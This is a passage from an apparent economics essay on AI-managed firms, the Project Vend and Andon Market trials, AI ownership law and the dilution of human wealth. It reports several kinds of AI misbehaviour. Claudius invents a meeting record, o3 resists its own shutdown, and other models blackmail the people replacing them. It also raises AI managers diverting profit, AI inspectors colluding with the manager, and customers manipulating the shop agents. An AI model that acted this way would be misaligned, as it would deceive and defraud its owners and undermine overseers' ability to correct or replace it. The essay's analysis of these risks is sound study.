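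Designers could also make an AI manager want money so that bonuses would motivate it. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to solve.

A manager with no interest in money may still want computing power for its own projects. B is then the value of the computing power it can divert, and the formula works as before. The manager may also be loyal to someone other than the owners. Kolt observes that private companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents do not by default show their users the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of a human agent. The medicine company's manager might keep choosing its developer's data centres over cheaper ones, which would benefit the developer's shareholders at the expense of the medicine company's.

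An owner can inspect an AI manager far more closely than a human one. She can record every message it sends, and she can try it out in thousands of invented situations before it gets the job. In the case with ten diversions, say that an inspection catches a cheating manager half the time, and that a manager that is caught loses both the bonus and whatever it diverted. The condition for honesty becomes

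pw ≥ (1 − d)(qw + B)

where d is the chance of being caught. With d at 0.5, the expected cost of the bonus falls from $18 million to about $6.4 million. With d at 0.9, it is about $1 million, and the shareholders keep almost everything. How well someone can check the manager then matters much more than how cleverly they design its pay.

Checking may be hard, however. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why even an AI supervisor doesn't know what its subordinates are doing. It hasn't read everything they have read. Nobody can yet work out from the billions of numbers inside a large model why it made a particular decision. A system's explanation of its choice may also differ from the reasoning that led to it. Kolt adds that it is odd to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform them. Owners would probably use other AI systems as inspectors, but these could share the manager's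 faults or cooperate with it.

A shareholder with a few hundred shares won't inspect the firm's AI manager herself. She depends on the board or a large investor to do it, and they may depend on the developer, since a firm that rents its AI manager over the internet usually can't examine the system's internal workings.

Copying also makes it more likely that many managers will steal at the same time. Imagine an investor with equal stakes in 1,000 firms, each of which has a 1 percent chance in any year that its manager will empty its accounts. If the managers are people who act independently, she loses about ten firms in a typical year. If every firm uses a copy of the same system with the same hidden flaw, she loses nothing in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. Over 50 years, her chance of losing everything is about 40 percent. Her average yearly loss is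 the same in both cases, but spreading her money across firms protects her only in the first.

*An Economy of AI Agents* raises this danger for mistakes as well as theft, since copies of one system will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Its example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that took about $1 trillion off the value of shares in 15 minutes.

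Finally, an owner can change what an AI manager wants by retraining it, which she can't do with a human manager. But she has to notice that something is wrong and be able to say what she wants instead. The manager may also resist. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist retraining: if its goal changes, it will no longer achieve its current one.

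### AI systems in charge of a shop

Theory can't settle how large B is for a real AI manager, or how often one cheats. Companies have begun to put AI systems in charge of small businesses, and the best-documented trial is *Project Vend* (2025), run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business, and the two companies wanted to see what would happen with real goods and customers.

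The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which an employee had asked for as a joke, and sold them for less than it paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99 percent of its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that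 did not exist.

Its records were unreliable too. On 1 April 2025, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to contact the company's security staff, then recorded a meeting with them that never took place. Anthropic could not determine the cause. An owner who relied on its notes would have had a false account of what happened.

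For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers and collect payment before placing an order. Its new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the checks.

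Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from giving things away. Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. In one message it reported that the business had reached $2,649.20 and was $12,287.25 short, an error of about $64. On some nights the two systems exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Under Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

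Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as the manager, Claudius, and had many of the same blind spots. This is only one case, and nobody had trained Cash for the job, but it is what one would expect when an owner uses a copy of the manager to check the manager.

Employees could also talk both systems into bad decisions. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash was ready to sign until somebody mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, another employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that his whole department had voted the same way.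 Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found their own ways to get free goods when Anthropic later let them test the system.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells games, books, candles and tote bags. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna sets the prices, chooses the stock and deals with suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves.

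Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired the staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. The best-known of these orders was for candles, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Andon Labs was running both shops and cafés in this way. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle purchasing, deliveries and messages to customers. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offer. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

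That makes them AI-run in the same sense as the medicine company, at least from day to day. They are not AI-owned, although Andon Market advertises itself as the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation on its website to "Luna, Owner". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the two human founders signed the lease. The founders can presumably also close the shop.

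### Incompetence and disloyalty

Claudius, Cash and Luna lost their owners money, but nothing in the reports of these trials suggests that they kept any of it. Kolt thinks that AI agents often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation, in which case bonuses and penalties address the wrong problem. Failures of competence should become less common as AI systems improve, but a disloyal manager would become more dangerous to owners as it became more capable.

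One way to tell an incompetent manager from a disloyal one is to look at who gains from its mistakes. A disloyal manager's mistakes will keep favouring the same party, while an incompetent manager's should favour no one in particular and become rarer as it gets better information.

In Project Vend, Claudius sold cubes below cost partly because it quoted prices without looking anything up, and losses became rare once it had the right figures and had to check them. That looks like incompetence, as does turning down $100 for $15 worth of soft drinks. But most of the other mistakes favoured the customers, and when discounts fell, refunds rose. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

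This is a kind of divided loyalty, since the manager served whoever was talking to it at the owner's expense. More intelligence alone might not fix it. Firmer instructions helped, and after the first phase Anthropic suggested training models directly on business decisions and rewarding sound ones. That could make them much better at keeping money for the owner, but it would also make them more like the systems Christiano worries about, which have learned to raise measured profit by any method that works.

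The trials offer much weaker evidence about theft. Claudius needed a person's approval before it could buy anything, and no manager in these shops had a realistic chance to steal a large sum. A human embezzler might also behave well for years in a job with nothing worth stealing. An AI system's good conduct when managing a fridge, or even $100,000, doesn't establish what it would do with a medicine company's accounts.

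Some researchers have set up conflicts between an AI system and the people it works for. A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes an early test in which Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave shopping tasks to agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Agents on both models sometimes went against the wishes of the person they were shopping for.

Later tests examined what AI systems do when they are about to be shut down or replaced. Arbel and colleagues describe work by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The result depended a good deal on wording. The model resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and several models resisted more after reading that they would never run again. In other experiments, models about to be replaced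 tried to blackmail the people responsible. Rauba and colleagues draw on these experiments to argue that a model can be relied on to behave only if its goals don't conflict with its instructions and nothing threatens its continued operation.

These situations were artificial, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, they are directly relevant to shareholders, whose last resort against a bad manager is to replace it. An AI manager about to be replaced by a system with different goals faces both a conflict of goals and a threat to its operation. If it behaves badly only under those conditions, owners could see years of good service and then have trouble when they try to replace it.

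AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that benefit the owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites evidence from experiments and German petrol stations that pricing algorithms can learn to coordinate on high prices without being told to. Customers pay the higher prices, and shareholders collect the profit unless a regulator recovers it through a fine. A high dividend therefore doesn't prove that the manager is acting in ways its owners would approve of.

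### Who may run a company, and who gets its profit

The law currently puts a person between the AI manager and the shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be human. But a board can leave most decisions to managers, so a company might keep a few human directors who approve whatever an AI system proposes. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects that the manager of a highly automated company would come to resemble a trustee, who looks after property and makes few business decisions. He also mentions a company in the United Arab Emirates where an AI system observes the board.

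Under this arrangement, the medicine company's shareholder has the same rights as a shareholder today. The company owns the profit, she receives a dividend when the directors declare one, and she can sue directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense. She cannot sue the AI manager in the same way. Kolt notes that the standard summary of American agency law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, which excludes software.

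The directors may not be worth suing either. As *An Economy of AI Agents* explains, few legal systems hold people liable for something they could not foresee or prevent. A director who had no way of knowing that the AI manager would divert the profit might owe the shareholders nothing. The law could make one registered person liable for everything an AI agent does, but that person would bear a risk they can't control.

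*An Economy of AI Agents* considers the alternative of treating an AI agent as a legal person, as the law already treats companies. The agent would hold assets in its own name, so people it harmed could sue it and a court could seize those assets. But owners would then have a manager with its own money, so whether the law should allow this is a question about property rights as much as about management.

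Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. The owners must register their names, and they normally risk only what they have invested. Authority within the company comes from a digital key. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission without needing to know which system is using it.

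The owners are entitled to the profit, but the holder of the full key can spend the company's assets as it likes. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to discipline A-corps. If an AI manager gives too much power to systems that don't share its goals, those systems will waste the company's money, and the company will eventually fail. The surviving A-corps will be those that pursue a consistent set of goals.

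A company run by AI managers will generally pursue the managers' goals. If they want to earn money for shareholders, competition will favour companies that do this well. If they want something else, competition will favour companies that are good at protecting their resources for that purpose, which may include keeping them from the owner. She could then own a company that grows every year and never pays her anything. Much would therefore depend on whether she could take back control of the company.

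Some legal scholars have asked whether a company could exist with no human owners. Shawn Bayern describes a way to do this with a limited liability company, whose owners are called members. The founder writes an agreement that commits the company to follow the decisions of a piece of software, and then leaves. The company then has no members, so nobody has a right to its profit. The software can keep reinvesting the money for as long as the courts accept the arrangement.

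A company could also lose its owners by accident. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them out and takes payments. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps running. Some owners might discard the record on purpose, because the state can't easily tax a business it can't connect to anyone. An untaxed service could charge less than its competitors and drive them out.

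Fagan would apply old rules of property law to both cases. If an AI system has a traceable owner, he would give that owner whatever the system produces, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent creates without instructions. Under Fagan's rule, though, if the medicine company's manager set up a hundred new agents without asking, their earnings would belong to the company and so indirectly to its shareholders.

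If nobody can trace an AI system to its owner, Fagan would usually give it to the first person who gains access and takes control. The government or a charity would add a reward if the effort would otherwise not be worthwhile. A system on somebody's private server would instead go to the server's owner. The aim is to return ownerless AI systems to people who will maintain them and pay taxes. But shareholders who could not prove that a profitable system came from their company would lose it to whoever took control first.

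## Whether owners' wealth would keep up as the economy grows

A shareholder can keep all her shares and still own a shrinking part of the economy's wealth, because the economy keeps producing new firms that she doesn't own. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that humans as a whole would fall behind AI systems in this way. He expects the human share of wealth to shrink rapidly even if people start out owning all the capital, there is no war, and the law keeps working.

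### Why old owners lose ground

Millidge's historical example is the landed aristocracy, which ran the government and owned most of the capital of its time, in the form of farmland. The Industrial Revolution needed enormous investments in canals, railways and factories, so these families should have been in a perfect position to profit from it. Instead, they went from dominating society to being minor players within 100 to 200 years. He gives five reasons for this decline and thinks all of them would apply to human owners in an AI economy.

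Owners can fall behind when capital changes form, as it did during industrialization. Farmland earned a modest, predictable return. A factory was riskier but could earn far more, and its owner could use the profit to build another. Industrialists who began with very little overtook families that kept their money in land. AI may also create kinds of capital that nobody can buy yet, and people who own most of today's capital may be slow to switch to them.

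Investors in an index fund don't have to guess which industry will do best, but their wealth could still grow more slowly than the economy because no fund holds all of it. Most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution came from new firms in a few new industries, and a fund of established businesses would have missed it. Many industrialists started with a small loan and one mine or factory, then paid for the next out of profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Successful websites and apps later needed so little money that their founders could keep large stakes.

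Some of the value of owners' property also goes to those who do business with them. For example, a landlord might own the only three building plots in a town, each worth $1,000 a year as farmland. Three industrialists want to build factories on them and could pay up to $4,000, $7,000 and $10,000 a year. If the landlord knew these limits, he could charge each tenant the maximum and collect $21,000. If he doesn't know them, he has to set one rent. His best choice is $7,000, which brings in $14,000 from two factories and leaves him the third plot to farm. The most productive industrialist keeps $3,000. If many landlords have similar plots, competition pushes the rent down towards $1,000, and the industrialists keep nearly $18,000. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up their own capital from gains like these, because people won't understand the new economy well enough to set prices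 that capture all the value.

Losses from this dilution compound, and this is the part of Millidge's argument that most needs to be worked out in numbers. His remaining reason is the familiar one that managers know much more about a firm than its investors do, and investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. He therefore thinks people could lose real power over the economy well before they lose their share of it, regardless of any agency rents their managers take.

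He expects people who invest well to get much richer, and he thinks almost everyone might live far better than today even as the human share of wealth falls towards zero. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house and modern medicine than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Let total capital grow by a factor G in each round of growth, and let a fraction L of the gain on the old owners' capital leak to others. Each round then multiplies the old owners' wealth by

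1 + (1 − L)(G − 1)

If total capital doubles but an owner loses half of her gain, her $100 becomes $150. She is richer, but she needed $200 to keep her share. After ten such doublings, total capital is 1,024 times as large.

| Part of the gain that leaks | Old owners' wealth after ten doublings | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 974 times as high | 95% |
| 10% | 613 times as high | 60% |
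| 50% | 58 times as high | 5.6% |
| 90% | 2.6 times as high | 0.25% |

Millidge writes that incumbents can't keep their position in a growing economy unless they capture 100 percent of the value, and that even a 1 percent leak starts a geometric decline. That is true, but the decline is very slow. With a 1 percent leak, the economy has to double about 138 times to halve the owners' share, which would make it more than 10^41 times its original size. It would probably run out of resources to keep growing long before that.

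His conclusion therefore depends on the leak being large. He thinks it is, since he says the share of value going to incumbents is "probably" below 50 percent, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, but he cites no data. He could mean a share of each round's gain or a share of all capital at the end of each round. If old owners get less than half of each round's gain, they have less than 5.6 percent of the total after ten doublings. If they hold less than half of all capital at the end of each round, they have less than 0.1 percent after ten doublings, and their wealth hasn't grown, since half of a doubled total is what they had before. He probably means the gain, because the second reading doesn't fit his own prediction that well-invested fortunes will grow quickly.

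Faster growth makes the dilution happen sooner. Ten doublings take 250 years if capital doubles every 25 years, but 20 years if it doubles every two. But owners' wealth also grows sooner, and in this model it never falls.

An owner's wealth could fall in two ways. Her old assets may lose value, as Albrecht expects of machines that rapid progress makes obsolete. An owner with two thirds of her money in assets that AI makes worthless would end up with half of what she started with, even if the remaining third gained 50 percent. An owner may also spend too much. If capital doubles every five years and she receives only half of the gain, her wealth grows by about 8 percent a year before spending, while the economy grows by about 15 percent. If she then spends 10 percent of her wealth a year because everyone around her seems to be getting rich, she slowly becomes poorer.

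### Who receives the leak

Wealth that owners lose reduces the human share only if it goes to someone who isn't human. When a start-up takes customers from an old firm, its founders and investors gain at the expense of the old firm's shareholders, but humanity owns as much as before if all of them are people. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano considers the objection that chance and imperfect control prevent owners from capturing everything their capital produces. He doesn't think this is much of a problem, but he worries that much of the world's influence could pass to machines with alien values when machine intelligence arrives.

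Millidge himself notes that the industrialists did so well partly because they could demand good terms, since few people knew how to run a factory and many had land to rent. AI might reverse this, because anyone could copy the know-how, while chips, land and power stations would stay scarce.

Today, founders and early employees get part of the biggest new fortunes, which prevents the heirs of old fortunes from taking everything. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people can own and leave to their children. Wealthy families would then have a much better chance of staying on top than the aristocracy had, because the aristocracy did not own the industrialists who overtook it.

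So the two sides disagree mostly about whether AI systems will keep income for themselves. Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic reason to build AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals, since a system that does what people want is more useful. He thinks systems with their own goals will appear anyway, either by mistake, because people who want to cause harm build them, or because firms gradually give their AI systems more independence.

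### What happened to the landowners

Trammell and Patel agree with Millidge that the Industrial Revolution moved wealth, and eventually political power, from landowners to a middle class. But landowners could have lost their lead without becoming poorer, and Millidge gives no figures for how their fortunes changed.

In Britain, some landowners did very well out of industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Others collected royalties on the coal under their fields, or rents from the towns that spread across them. The Grosvenor family is still among the richest in the country, thanks largely to its land in Mayfair and Belgravia, which was once pasture on the edge of London. Landowners who owned only farmland did much worse, particularly from the 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents.

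A few rich dukes are weak evidence about the average landowner, because families that stayed rich are easier to notice than families that sold their land. Still, these cases suggest that much depended on whether a family already owned something in demand in the new economy. An owner of coal or city land could get rich without understanding steam engines. In an AI economy, sites with cheap power might gain value in the same way, while ordinary houses might be more like the farms.

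The aristocracy's decline is also poor evidence about dilution, because it had other causes. Death duties and two world wars broke up many estates in the twentieth century, and the House of Lords lost its power to block legislation in a political fight in 1911. Taxes and political decisions can end a rentier class even when its investment returns would have kept it comfortable.

Families also divide their fortunes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives the example of a tycoon who has four children, each of whom has four more, and so on until the great-great-great-grandchildren are ordinary middle-class people. If a generation lasts 30 years and each of four children is to end up as rich as the parent, the fortune has to grow by about 4.7 percent a year, net of spending. That is hard today but would be easy at the returns some people expect from AI. The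 post adds that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a rich person have thousands of children. With 1,000 children, the fortune would have to grow by about 26 percent a year.

Aristocrats addressed this problem with the entail, or fee tail, which kept an estate in the family by preventing the heir from selling it or leaving it to anyone else. Most Western countries abolished entails one to two centuries ago, but Trammell and Patel point out that family trusts can already do something similar, and they expect more people to use them.

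### Getting into the fastest-growing firms

Dilution also depends on whether ordinary owners can buy into new firms while those firms are growing fastest. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small, young firms that expand quickly, largely by taking business from older ones. These firms are usually private at that stage, so only founders, early employees and large investors share in the gains. Trammell and Patel wrote that at the end of 2025 the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but Americans couldn't do so through their workplace pension accounts.

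Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets, such as secret technology. Outsiders find it hard to value a secret, and publishing the details would make it less valuable. A large investor can send experts to look at the technology, but a small investor on the stock market can't, so they will pay less for the shares.

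Investors who can't buy private firms could fall behind as the economy grows. Suppose public firms start with 81 percent of all corporate capital and grow by 10 percent a year, while private firms start with 19 percent and grow by 25 percent. If all firms reinvest everything and no private firms go public, total capital is 3.9 times as large after ten years, but an investor who could buy only public firms has 2.6 times what she started with. Her share of total capital has fallen by about a third, even though her wealth grew every year and nobody took any of it.

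Real investors have some ways around this. A public company may own part of a private one, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and banks lend their depositors' money to private firms. Many private firms also eventually go public to reach a larger pool of money. But extreme inequality would weaken their reason to do so. If a few people owned almost everything, everyone else's savings would be too small to justify going public.

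One reply is that AI advisers could invest for everyone. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that everyone would have access to about equally good advisers and would therefore earn the same return. Each person's share of wealth would then stay roughly what it was when AI took over, and absolute wealth could rise enormously.

However, good advice doesn't help people whom the law or the seller bars from an investment. Richer people can also pay for more advice, even if, as Trammell and Patel think, people with equal budgets will get equally good advice. Between 1980 and 2010, the American universities with the largest endowments earned higher returns on them than universities with smaller ones. Piketty thinks this is because large funds can hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments.

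AI could narrow the gap by valuing intangible assets more accurately or by pooling many small savings into one large fund, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close completely. But these barriers mostly help rich people increase their wealth relative to poorer people. An AI system would have at least as much trouble as a person in getting permission to buy shares in a private company, unless it worked inside the company and could take part of its pay in shares.

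### Why the patient end up with more

In the simple model of accumulation, the most patient savers end up with almost everything, even if everybody earns the same return. For example, two groups of owners might both earn 10 percent a year. The spenders start with 99 percent of all wealth and spend 4 percent of what they have at the end of each year, while the savers start with 1 percent and spend 1 percent of theirs. After about 150 years the two groups are equally rich, and after about 300 years the savers own 99 percent.

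The rate of return doesn't affect these dates, because it multiplies both groups' wealth equally, but it does affect how well the spenders live. If both groups earn 10 percent, the spenders' wealth grows by 5.6 percent a year even as their share disappears. At 3 percent, their wealth shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year, and after 300 years they have about 3 percent of what they started with.

The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that the most patient people would eventually own all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that this happens within a finite time in an economy where households can't borrow. The less patient households in such a model can still live on wages, but full automation would take those wages away.

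Wealth also moves towards people who predict better, an idea that economists call market selection. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and prediction in a single number, the survival index of investor i:

log βᵢ − Σₛ ρₛ log(ρₛ/ρᵢₛ)

Here βᵢ measures investor i's patience. In the paper's simplest example, it is the fraction of wealth that the investor reinvests each period. The true probability of event s is ρₛ, and investor i believes it is ρᵢₛ. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption falls towards zero over time.

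Suppose harvests are good in 60 percent of years. One investor knows this and reinvests 95 percent of her wealth each year, which gives her an index of −0.051. Another thinks the chance is 50 percent but reinvests 99 percent, which gives him an index of −0.030. He eventually owns almost all the wealth, despite being wrong about the harvest. Luck can delay this, though. If they start equally rich, she has about a one in eight chance of being richer than him after a century.

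Blume and Easley assume in their theorem that the total amount available to consume never rises above a fixed limit, so anyone whose share falls toward zero must end up consuming almost nothing. They warn that their conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly. With fast growth, less patient owners can keep getting richer even as their share shrinks toward zero, as the spenders who earn 10 percent do.

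The result also assumes complete markets, in which investors can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that selection can fail without them. A market that excludes most people from investing in private firms is incomplete. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), market selection fails because new people keep entering the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where newcomers arrive with no wealth and capital can substitute for labour. In some cases the most patient people own all the capital, and in others less patient people keep some of it.

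In Blume and Easley's economy of limited size, an investor's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether they survive. But in a growing economy, the less risk-averse investor survives, according to *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011).

Taking more risk helps only up to a point. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it otherwise. If she stakes 20 percent of her wealth each time, she typically grows richer by about 2 percent a round. If she stakes 60 percent, a few extremely lucky runs make her average result higher, but she typically loses about 8 percent a round. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake with the highest typical growth, here 20 percent of wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule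 will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

They also think it would become much harder for a family to recover after spending its fortune. Today an heir who wastes the family's money can get a job and save from his wages, and so can his children. Without wages, the family would have no way to rebuild its wealth. The winners would therefore be people who start rich, save almost everything and find a way to stop their heirs from spending it.

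### Savers that never spend

AI systems might be the most patient savers. A system that owned assets and had no use for food, housing or holidays could reinvest nearly everything it earned, so its β would be close to 1.

An AI system would still have running costs. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, treats people and machines alike as users of scarce resources. In the Darden School of Business's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, he says that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity" and that the economic function is the same. At $2 an hour, running an AI system all year costs about $17,500. That is nearly 2 percent of a $1 million fortune and almost nothing out of $1 billion. A billionaire who lives on $50,000 a year also uses up almost none of their fortune, so an AI system's running costs matter less than what else it would spend money on.

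Some AI systems would not want to save forever. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive imagines an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and that works, invests and spends its money on paperclips. While it is buying paperclips, other investors' wealth grows relative to its own. Guive favours giving AI systems property rights, partly because a system with property would have more to lose from a rebellion. But these rights could also leave human owners with a permanent class of very patient competitors.

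How quickly those competitors caught up would depend on both spending and returns. Suppose AI systems begin with 0.1 percent of all wealth and spend nothing, while people spend 3 percent of theirs a year. If both earn the same return, the AI systems need about 227 years to own half of all wealth. If the AI systems earn 20 percent a year and people earn 15 percent, they need about 95 years, though human wealth would still grow by almost 12 percent a year. A modest advantage in investing could therefore end people's lead sooner than lower spending alone would, which makes it important that human owners can use equally good AI advisers.

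New firms might also stop needing money from human savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain and extend automation. Breakaway could happen while people own all the machines. But if AI systems owned some of them, those systems could pay for their own expansion, much as Millidge's industrialists used the profits from one factory to pay for the next.

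A human owner could invest part of her fortune as patiently as the AI systems. If she put half of it in a trust that reinvested everything and earned as high a return as anyone else, that half would never shrink as a share of total wealth. Her family would then keep at least half of its original share even if she spent the other half, provided that none of her heirs ever drew on the trust.

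## What human wants would cost in a much richer world

An owner whose share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking can still live well if the things she wants are cheap. The fourth premise is that what owners want would cost only a small part of output. Whether this holds depends on what they want, because growth makes some things almost free but leaves others as hard to get as before.

### Four kinds of want

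Bodily needs and comforts, such as food, warmth and a dry house, have natural limits. Someone who eats well today would eat about the same amount in an economy a thousand times as large. If food prices stayed the same, the share of output spent on her meals would be a thousandth of what it is today.

Services that AI can supply, such as medical advice, teaching and bookkeeping, would probably get cheaper too, because supplying them mostly takes computing power. Customers' time also limits how much they can use these services, since nobody can take more than 24 hours of lessons a day.

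But buyers use some of these services against each other, so demand for them has no obvious limit. In his Forethought essay on human labour, Trammell suggests that spending on lawyers could still level off, because beyond some point the outcome depends on the evidence. Military spending might keep rising if the side with the larger budget almost always wins. Spending on medicine might also keep rising, because people might go on paying for extra years of life indefinitely.

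The cost of positional goods and unique places doesn't fall with growth. Say a famous beach goes to the highest bidder, and every rich person would pay up to 1 percent of their wealth for it. The two richest have $300 billion and $200 billion, so the richest gets it for just over $2 billion. If everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold, the price rises to just over $2 trillion, which is the same share of the winner's fortune as before. Someone who starts with $100,000 can't buy the beach before or after the growth. Trammell's other examples include historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets.

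Finally, some people want to change the world on a large scale, for instance by settling other planets or spreading a religion. Trammell gives the example of a total utilitarian, a person who wants as much happiness in the world as possible and therefore values creating new happy beings. Leaving out the human services in his version, her satisfaction is

αG + 10(1 − e^(−C))

where C is what she consumes herself, G is what she spends on creating happy artificial minds, and α is how much she values each unit of that spending. She stops adding to her own consumption when another unit would give her less than α, which happens at C = ln(10/α). If α is 0.1, she stops at about 4.6 units. With a budget of 10 units she keeps 46 percent for herself, and with 1,000 units she keeps less than half a percent. Her personal wants are modest, but she could still find a use for everything the world produces.

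The premise is most plausible for owners who want comfort and ordinary services. Owners who want the best beach or a galaxy full of happy minds need a large share of total wealth, however much the economy grows.

### The cost of comfort for everyone

This estimate uses $200,000 a year per person as a generous standard of comfort. The United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion, so paying that amount to everyone, whether or not they own anything, would cost about $1,640 trillion a year. That is roughly 14 times the $117 trillion of goods and services that the International Monetary Fund estimates the world produced in 2025.

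| Annual growth of world output | Years until output equals the bill | Years until the bill is 5% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89 | 191 |
| 10% | 28 | 59 |
| 30% | 10 | 22 |

No large economy has ever kept up 30 percent growth for long. At that rate, output after ten years would be large enough to cover the cost of what people want, but only if nobody used any of it to build or replace machines, which would stop growth. After 22 years of such growth, the cost would take only 5 percent of output.

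These figures use today's prices, but part of what $200,000 buys now is the work of people who earn much less, such as cleaners and cooks. Machines could do that work. But the money also buys a better address than most people can afford, which growth can't give to everyone.

Energy is a useful check because it doesn't depend on prices. If 10 billion people each used 10 kilowatts around the clock, they would use 100 terawatts (trillion watts). The average American uses slightly less than 10 kilowatts, counting a share of industry and transport. The 100 terawatts would be about 0.06 percent of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Solar panels in sunny deserts could supply that much from about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. If each person also had ten AI assistants that drew a kilowatt each, the total would double to 0.12 percent.

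In online debates about gradual disempowerment, people who expect AI to leave humans comfortable have sometimes given a much lower figure, putting the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of world output. That comes to about $143 per person a year, or 39 cents a day, which would buy enough wheat at wholesale prices to keep an adult alive, with a little left over for other food. Farming, forestry and fishing make up about 4 percent of world output, not counting the cost of processing the food, taking it to shops or cooking it.

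The 1 percent figure also leaves out housing, heating, clean water and medicine. One reply in the same debates is that keeping people as comfortable as they are today costs closer to 100 percent of today's output. That is too high, since some of today's output goes to investment and weapons, but it is a better starting point for estimating the cost of living well. If output grew a thousandfold and prices stayed the same, all of today's output would still be only 0.1 percent of the new total.

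### When a small share of output is still a high price

All these calculations are weak because they hold prices fixed. Meeting a need can take a tiny share of the world's resources and still be unaffordable, because the price of those resources depends on what other buyers would pay.

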